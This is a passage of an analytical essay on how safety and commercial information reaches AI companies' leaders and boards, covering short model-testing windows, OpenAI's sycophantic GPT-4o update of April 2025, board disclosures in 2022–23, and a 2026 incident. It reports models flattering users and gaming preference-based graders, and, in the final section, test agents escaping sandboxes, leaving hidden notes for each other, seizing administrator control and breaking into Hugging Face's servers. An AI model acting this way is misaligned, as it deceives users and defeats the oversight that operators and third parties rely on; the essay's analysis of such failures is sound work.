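That reply has some merit, because a program can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks, and six months may have been unusually generous because GPT-4 was so new. The number of days alone doesn't determine how good the testing was. But automated tests mostly find what somebody has thought to look for, and Windows Central reports that, according to a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, dangerous capabilities emerged two months in. If detection takes sixty days and the test lasts seven, D is larger than W before anyone has written a report, so cutting the latency to zero would make no difference.

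Safety information arrives too late here, because of the schedule more than the reporting line. A company could give its testers direct access to the chief executive and still launch before they had any results. Windows Central also mentions a report that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o in 2024 before the safety team had run its tests. Testers in that position can stop a launch only by persuading someone to cancel a plan, which is much harder than informing a decision that is still open.

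The pace of releases makes long tests difficult to restore. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1, so a six-month test of GPT-5.1 would have ended long after its successor was on sale, unless OpenAI had released both much later. A company that chose to wait alone would also see its usage fall, probably within days.

By July 2026 outside testers were describing the same time pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them got days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said these limits exist because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". That also gives testers a reason not to complain about the schedule.

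The customers who tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks to see whether it did useful work had more time than some safety testers say they get. The comparison is loose, because the safety testers were speaking seven months later about other models, and OpenAI's own staff may have tested GPT-5.2 for much longer. A company could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how long customers and safety testers had with each model.

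Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the launch is the wrong deadline because a smart model with bad aims could do harm earlier, during training or internal tests. If he is right, W ends on the day the company first gives the model access to something it could damage, and testing in the last weeks before a release starts too late.

### When commercial news was slow

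Dashboards and rival launches are the easiest commercial signals to notice. Complaints about quality are more like a tester's unease, and Anthropic had trouble with them in the summer of 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its Claude models were making some answers worse. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first fault to 5 August. The company fixed it 30 days later, on 4 September, and announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes of all the reported problems. That announcement came 38 days after the first fault began, nearly three times as long as OpenAI took to declare a code red after Gemini 3's release.

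The early complaints looked like normal variation, as they would with Claude Code the following year. Anthropic investigated once complaints became more frequent in late August. According to its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and peaked at 16% on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Detailed user reports helped engineers identify the faults.

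A problem in 0.8% of requests can easily go unnoticed in an average. The share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania was less than a tenth of that, though shares of users and requests aren't strictly comparable. Some of the slowness that critics attribute to a company's priorities may therefore come from the rarity of the problem. Rarity doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't searching for signs of distress, but even if it had been, they would have taken longer to detect than a fall in daily users.

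The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 add two kinds of delay, one in finding a fault's cause and the other in choosing a remedy. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of a bug that made the program forget its earlier reasoning, because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. In the other case, Anthropic had deliberately lowered the program's default level of reasoning to make it faster, and users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. The complaints reached people who could act on them, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find and change. Most users left it alone, and the company restored the higher default only after hearing from more customers.

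OpenAI was also slow to fix a commercial problem. In December 2025, Kahn and colleagues cited a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put OpenAI's share of the business market at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Calcalist reported that in 2026 Simo was telling employees that Anthropic's progress should be a wake-up call. The company later missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Menlo's investment gave OpenAI a good reason to doubt the market-share estimate, but executives can find a good reason to doubt most unwelcome figures, including those from a safety team.

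## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, is unusually frank about what staff had noticed before the launch. A New York Times investigation adds details from employees and contradicts the company on one important point.

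### How OpenAI built and chose the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

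The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes rate answers higher when those answers agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested those on some of its users. The best performer was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

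### Which evidence could stop a launch

OpenAI's post-mortem sets out the kinds of evidence it collected before releasing a model. Only safety evaluations had a clear power to block.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result in April | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No such power described |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates | Yes |
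| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" | Not formally |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Favourable | No such power described |

OpenAI was also developing evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block launches. A model could therefore fall short of the company's honesty standards without automatically failing its safety review.

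The tests that could block a launch mostly looked for deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic chatbot can harm someone who asks an innocent question. The staff who noticed a problem were on Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and their doubt seems to have been treated as a comment on the product's personality. If they had reported that the updated model gave instructions for making a weapon, the company would have had a formal reason to stop the launch.

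### Why sycophancy had no number

Sycophancy was already a well-known danger. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had "an entire section" on the subject. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made any of that research part of its launch process.

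The A/B test was a poor substitute. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models can exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them, making answers look better without improving them. In a 2025 essay, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert quotes a related suggestion from another researcher, John Schulman, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users in an A/B test do both. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. The test therefore measured much the same thing as the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to pass.

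The return rate was also ambiguous. In the autumn of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But a rise in daily returns could be good for the business and still be a sign that some users were doing badly, which the A/B test couldn't detect.

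### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' spot checks.

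By this account, OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts when it decided to release the update, so faster reporting would have made little difference. The company had not measured sycophancy, and it gave the testers' sense that something was wrong less weight than the A/B test results. The choice resembles the experiments in which people favoured whichever quality they saw as a number, though OpenAI's leaders also had a better reason to trust the A/B test, which was based on feedback from real users.

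Some information may also have been filtered out before it reached decision-makers. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. A member of the team said that HH felt off, and the reporters describe HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

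Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but the formal test notes mentioned only tone. The notes would then have left out the most useful word in a fairly specific warning. In its account, OpenAI says only that "we" decided, which doesn't show whether the person with the final say had read the Slack channel, the testers' notes or a summary of them.

Altman had received a related signal earlier, in March, when he and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar". The emails reached the chief executive directly, about a month before the launch, though they didn't identify a fault in a particular version and HH wasn't yet finished.

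### Two days of public complaints

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about unearned flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

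Public complaints changed the decision in roughly two days, although most were as subjective as the testers' doubts. Their advantages included their large number and the examples people posted, which an executive could judge without trusting the person who found them. OpenAI's account mentions no comparable examples from its testers.

The complaints also gave OpenAI a stronger reason to act. Acting on the doubts before the launch would have meant keeping the old version of GPT-4o, and acting after it meant going back to an old version, which was much the same remedy. But by Sunday the company was being embarrassed in front of a user base that it put at 500 million people a week.

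The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly, despite the complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the company's "most vocal users" hated HH, but vocal users aren't a random sample, and most people may have gone on liking it. If so, OpenAI withdrew a popular model because it had come to believe that popularity was the wrong standard, a view the Model Spec had already implied.

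The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that had problems of its own. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Even after the public complaints, OpenAI accepted this known fault, which it couldn't yet measure, because returning to an older version would have lost GG's measurable gains in maths, science and coding.

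### The case for launching anyway

A tester's unease about a model is often a false alarm. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps a hundred or more signals to check before a release, and that nearly all of them looked good. He finds it impressive, in some ways, that such failures don't happen more often. He also rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, because the people he talks to who train chatbots' behaviour have more immediate problems than user retention. He may well be right about the training, but the Times reports that the return rate helped HH stand out from the other candidates.

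An example with invented numbers shows how informative a vague doubt might be. Suppose that 10 in every 100 updates have a serious fault of this kind, and that faulty updates do as well in A/B tests as sound ones. A favourable test then leaves the chance of a fault at 10%, however many users take part. Suppose also that testers feel something is off with 6 of the 10 faulty updates and 18 of the 90 sound ones. They will then doubt 24 updates, 6 of them faulty, so a doubt increases the chance of a fault from 10% to 25%.

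A company that cancelled every launch on such a doubt would be wrong three times out of four, which supports Lambert's point. But it could postpone the launch for a week or two while it works out what the testers have noticed. If further testing reliably finds the fault, waiting is worthwhile whenever the delay does less than a quarter of the harm of a faulty launch. At five major updates a year, the company would wait about once a year. This calculation would change if testers complained about nearly every model, so a company would need to record past doubts and whether they proved right.

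More testing could probably have found this fault. Anthropic's evaluation was three years old, and OpenAI was already working on its own. The testers' doubt was most useful as a reason to finish that evaluation before the launch.

### What became of the promise

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on rough measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

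By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with GPT-5 that month, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same kind of grading produced the test results, they may share a weakness with the April A/B test, since the model could have learned to score well with the grader rather than to be less sycophantic.

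GPT-4o's high sycophancy score didn't lead OpenAI to withdraw it quickly. OpenAI had meant to retire the model when GPT-5 came out, but it remained available until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. Keeping an old model for people who want it is different from launching a new one, so this didn't break the promise.

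GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is a better test. A month earlier, OpenAI had created new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Instant model did slightly worse on both than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August version. In A/B tests it seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence in both results was low. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating. The promise set no threshold, so a small and uncertain decline needn't have triggered it. Still, the release shows that OpenAI was willing to launch a model with a measured decline in one of the areas it had singled out for concern.

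Willison complained that the document contained "vanishingly little detail" about what the new evaluations tested. Without that detail, readers outside the company can't easily judge how serious a slight decline was.

OpenAI says its A/B measurements have wide error bars because the tests are small and bad responses are rare. Safety problems are therefore harder to detect than user preferences, even when a company measures both in the same test. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 users, if 52% prefer the new model, its lead over an even split is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. If a serious problem affects 0.07% of users, the test would include about seven of them, and a 20% increase would add only one or two, which could easily happen by chance. The company would know the commercial result by launch day but might need months of data from the released product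 to get the safety result.

The evidence from OpenAI's later launches is somewhat more favourable. Before releasing its GPT-Live voice models in July 2026, the company had people probe them for weaknesses from very early in development, then ran two more rounds of testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the early findings led it to concentrate on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. The larger model's score for emotional reliance, where higher is safer, rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on difficult prompts written for the purpose. On prompts from real conversations it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that wasn't statistically significant. In September OpenAI reported that it had run its GPT-6 Astra model through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted instances of misaligned behaviour.

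These are real improvements in measurement, and human testers influenced the voice models while there was still time to change them. None of these results shows that OpenAI held back a launch because a model felt wrong despite good numbers, which was the harder part of the promise. System cards are unlikely to document such a case because OpenAI publishes them for models it releases. Some internal documents may yet become public. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reported in June 2026 that New York's attorney general had subpoenaed the company for information on subjects including user engagement and sycophancy.

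## What OpenAI's board was told in 2022 and 2023

In the GPT-4o case, the information stopped somewhere among OpenAI's staff and executives. The board of directors sits above them and can dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, told a jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself. Piedmont Exedra reported his testimony and that of Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 to 2023. She believed that OpenAI's nonprofit structure would help it resist pressure from investors, but only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

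By November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors, so they depended on others to tell them what was happening there.

Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Lawyers questioned the main witnesses under oath in 2025, and jurors in Oakland, California, watched recordings of several of them in May 2026. Press accounts fill some gaps but are weaker evidence, especially when one outlet summarises another.

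### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said she wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had told the same story on a podcast in 2024. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, but he didn't dispute her account in the reply quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

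Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. But her account agrees with Toner's on the main point. McCauley also confirmed in a deposition that the failure to tell the board was one of its reasons for firing Altman, according to extracts published in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

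The launch was commercial news as well as safety news. A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, says Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion investment. It says that when ChatGPT became a hit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged Altman to release a paid version and kept checking on progress. The filing gives only one side's account, but if it is right, an investor was following OpenAI's products more closely than some of OpenAI's directors could. The board was short of both commercial and safety information, which doesn't fit the idea that commercial information travels faster, at least on the last step, to the board.

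Toner testified that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the directors in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But seeing a model demonstrated isn't enough to know when the company will release a product or what testing it will do first.

OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from the public, too late to ask for a delay. A defender of Altman could say that nobody thought of ChatGPT as a matter for the board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that while the company was developing the GPT models, there was no sense that they would be commercial products. That might excuse not telling the board about an early research model, but it is a weaker excuse for November 2022 if Microsoft had already made its investment depend on revenue.

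### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review AI systems before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Toner said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She compared making AI models to alchemy, because there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe.

In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India before the safety board had approved it. The best source is a letter to Altman that Senator Warren's office published in August 2024, although it relies on press reports. According to the letter, Microsoft first denied the test, then changed its account after a report by a former OpenAI employee and questions from the press. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) dates Microsoft's admission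 to 2026, which can't be right if the letter described it two years earlier.

It is much less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead anyway without OpenAI's leaders knowing at the time. The summary also says that Altman failed to mention the test at a board meeting and that McCauley heard about it informally afterwards. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), which draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, agrees that the outside directors learned of it informally. The two investigations may not be independent, though, because they may have relied on some of the same people.

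Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a blogger's summary of Hagey's reporting, goes further and says that Altman allowed the test. If he did, he withheld it from the directors, but he may not have heard of it yet when they met. When a lawyer asked McCauley in testimony whether Altman's "failure to disclose" the test was one of the incidents behind the firing, she answered "Yes". Her answer is good evidence that the directors held it against him, but it doesn't show when he learned of the test.

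That winter, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed under oath that this was another factor in the firing. A false statement like this can do more damage than silence, because directors who believe a review went well have no reason to ask about it.

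Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who testified for Musk's side, didn't think the model tested in India was a huge risk in itself. She was more worried about the precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Mowshowitz considers the test more serious than Campbell does, because text from it ended up in training data and so may have permanently affected later AI systems.

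I find Campbell's distinction more useful for judging the board's position. The directors needed to know that a partner could skip the review, since the same partner could skip it again with a more capable model. They didn't need to hear about every small test of a fairly safe model. If the press accounts are right, Microsoft had OpenAI's advice but gave it less weight than its own plans, and the outside directors then learned of the skipped review late and by chance.

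### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes Murati's sworn testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. She testified that in 2023 Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that the model didn't need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the board reviewed the model. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

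Murati is a fairly strong witness on this point. She had dealt with both men directly, and she wasn't trying to justify the firing. Reuters reported that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. But she now runs a rival company. Two people's accounts of legal advice can also differ because of a misunderstanding, though Murati didn't describe it as one.

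Some accounts of the episode leave out the review that Murati says took place. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer, an expert witness, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that it wasn't required. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. Molo still had to prove those assumptions, and Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that there was no review. Mowshowitz also writes as if the model had skipped the safety board. He thinks skipping it was "not crazy" but misreporting the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable.

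According to Murati, the model got its safety review because she doubted what Altman had told her and called or messaged someone to check. The outside directors learned of the dispute later, and McCauley testified that they "saw screenshots to that effect". The model had been reviewed by then, so for them the dispute was mainly evidence about Altman's reliability.

A clearer rule might have prevented the argument. In a letter, Warren's office quoted OpenAI's statement that a Deployment Safety Board would approve models "above a certain capability threshold", and asked what the threshold was. With a fixed rule like those in the Argentine bank's manual, Murati could have looked up whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, and Altman's recollection of legal advice would have mattered much less.

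### Altman's side, the review and the verdict

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman denied in court that he was a liar and said he considered himself trustworthy. It records no answer from him about ChatGPT, India or GPT-4 Turbo. A general denial is hard to weigh against specific claims, but the claims also come from people with something to defend. Toner and McCauley voted to fire him and lost their board seats when he returned.

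OpenAI's strongest point is the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's firing, completed in 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. Taylor said the firm had concluded that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", or on concerns about the pace of development or the company's finances.

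This seems to contradict McCauley, who named the India test and GPT-4 Turbo among the reasons. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews and didn't think any particular model was dangerous. Toner's description supports this reading. She said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. On the podcast, she said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes her conclusion that the board therefore couldn't know how well those processes were working. WilmerHale's finding is good evidence against the claim that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous model, but little evidence of whether they were getting accurate information.

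In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so we can't infer from the verdict which witnesses were right about the board.

### Why the directors couldn't see what was missing

The outside directors found out about several important matters without Altman raising them first.

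| What they learned | How they learned it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was out | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter | Sworn testimony |
| Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies | People at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund, and he emailed the board and Altman | Sworn testimony |
| Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India | McCauley heard informally after a board meeting | Press accounts |
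| Altman's account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo was in dispute | The directors saw screenshots | Sworn testimony |

The table leaves out everything Altman told the directors promptly, so it can't show how often he failed to tell them something. The startup fund counts slightly in his favour, since the directors got an answer once D'Angelo asked. Altman said that the arrangement was temporary and that he didn't benefit from it. But D'Angelo asked only because of a conversation at dinner, and directors can't ask about a fund, a launch or a test without some hint that it exists.

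The basic difficulty with having a single source is that directors can't easily detect omissions. They can check a false statement against a document, as Toner apparently did with the three enhancements, but if a chief executive leaves out the worst problem, the report can look exactly like one from a good year.

A second source helps even when it is incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive reports ten problems in a year and an auditor, working separately, reports eight. Four problems are on both lists, so the chief executive reported half of the problems the auditor found and probably about half of all the problems, which would make 20 in total. The two lists together contain 14 different problems, so the board probably still doesn't know about roughly six. From the chief executive's list alone, the directors couldn't tell whether ten problems were all of them or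 a small fraction.

The calculation works only if the sources are independent. If the auditor asks the chief executive what to look at, all eight problems will match, and the directors will conclude that the first list is complete. The same can happen when every presentation to a board goes through the chief executive's office, even if many different people present.

Innocent explanations also make omissions hard to spot. Toner said that Altman always had one ready, and Fortune (2024) describes this as a reason the board took so long to act. A busy chief executive might forget to mention a launch, or think a test too small to bring up. Such explanations become less convincing as they accumulate, but the directors could only count the omissions they had discovered.

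### The second sources they did have

D'Angelo's company, Quora, was an OpenAI customer, so he had dealings with OpenAI that didn't depend on Altman. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after the GPT-4 demonstration in 2022. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably leave. Brockman instead said that having D'Angelo as both customer and director caused communication difficulties inside the company.

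Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo. The directors had previously agreed that a director's conflict would be too great if they were closely involved with a company training competing models, but D'Angelo's company, Quora, only used other companies' models. Altman and Brockman may have had a real grievance about how D'Angelo dealt with staff. But if he had been removed, the outside directors would have lost a colleague who could hear about the company from someone other than its chief executive.

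Murati was another possible source of information for the board. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting, she complained about Altman's management, and he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. If this press account is accurate, it is the clearest case of filtering in the episode. However, the complaints were about management, which is also how Murati described her criticism in court.

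Sutskever, a company insider who also sat on the board, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever reached out to share those concerns. It isn't clear how long he waited to tell the other directors, but even with an insider on the board, the delay could have been many months.

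The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that the outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots and that he wrote them a 52-page memo. The memo put one executive's distrust of another in writing, so the directors could compare it with what Altman had told them. One claim was especially easy to check, because the directors only had to talk to one another. Altman had reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley said she had never said so.

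But much of the memo relied on screenshots from Murati, so the directors were now depending heavily on a new source. They fired Altman without giving him a chance to respond, as WilmerHale noted in its review. He might have corrected mistakes in the memo or supplied missing context. The directors also seem to have avoided explaining their decision because they were reluctant to expose Murati. She later testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

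A board can reduce this problem by having several ways to hear from staff before a crisis. In March 2024 OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which employees can use to raise concerns, including about AI safety. Warren's office asked in its letter how many reports the hotline had received and how many had gone to the directors. The second number matters more, because a hotline gives directors an independent source only if executives can't decide which reports they see.

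## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had learned too little because they depended heavily on their chief executive. In 2026, engineers and on-call staff had the missing information, and some had seen agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in.

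OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives times to the minute for many of the events, so outsiders can calculate delays more precisely than in the company's earlier cases. OpenAI wrote the report itself, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes to contain the models. A research model the company never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

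### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service, which becomes an unintended message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees this and the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that there is no need to stop it |
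| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it | Responders and the leaders in charge of incidents, who don't know about the message board |
| 7 July | Tests resume | The same people |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is safe | Staff know about the break-in but not about OpenAI's part in it |
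| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | Responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | Responders, who report to executives |

Some press summaries are less exact. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run, which seems to merge two episodes a month apart. OpenAI says the advice to let a test continue came on 27 June, and it hasn't said how the team that noticed the problem in May responded.

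The company also described the lapse in two ways on the same day. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have". The post's timeline omits the alert of 27 June, the clearest occasion on which staff looked into the agents' behaviour and let it continue.

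### How much of the delay came after someone had noticed

Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a warning is a different fault from failing to act on one, and the dates show roughly how much time was lost to each.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Had anyone at OpenAI noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May to about 26 May | 14 | No |
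| About 26 May to 27 June | 32 | Yes, an internal team |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | Yes, the team and the on-call staff |
| 5 July to 11 July | 6 | Yes, but the leaders in charge of incidents knew only part of it |
| 11 July to 19 July | 8 | Not the break-in |

Someone at OpenAI knew about the agents' behaviour for about 46 of the 60 days between the first note on the message board and the start of the break-in, so slow detection explains less than a quarter of that period. This count slightly overstates what the company knew, because the agents built a new message board on 8 July that nobody noticed until after the break-in.

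OpenAI opened the security incident of 5 July because a service had failed, about 40 days after the team's observation in May. The observation still hadn't reached the leaders handling the incident, and it was 42 days old when tests resumed. If those leaders learned of it only through the investigation that began on 19 July, it took about 54 days to reach them. By comparison, news of Gemini 3 was available to OpenAI's leaders the same day, because it was public.

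OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to those leaders. This could mean nobody told them, or that someone did and they didn't understand what it meant. Other leaders, such as those in research, may have known more. OpenAI also has not said when its internal Safety Advisory Group or the board-level Safety and Security Committee first heard of the problem.

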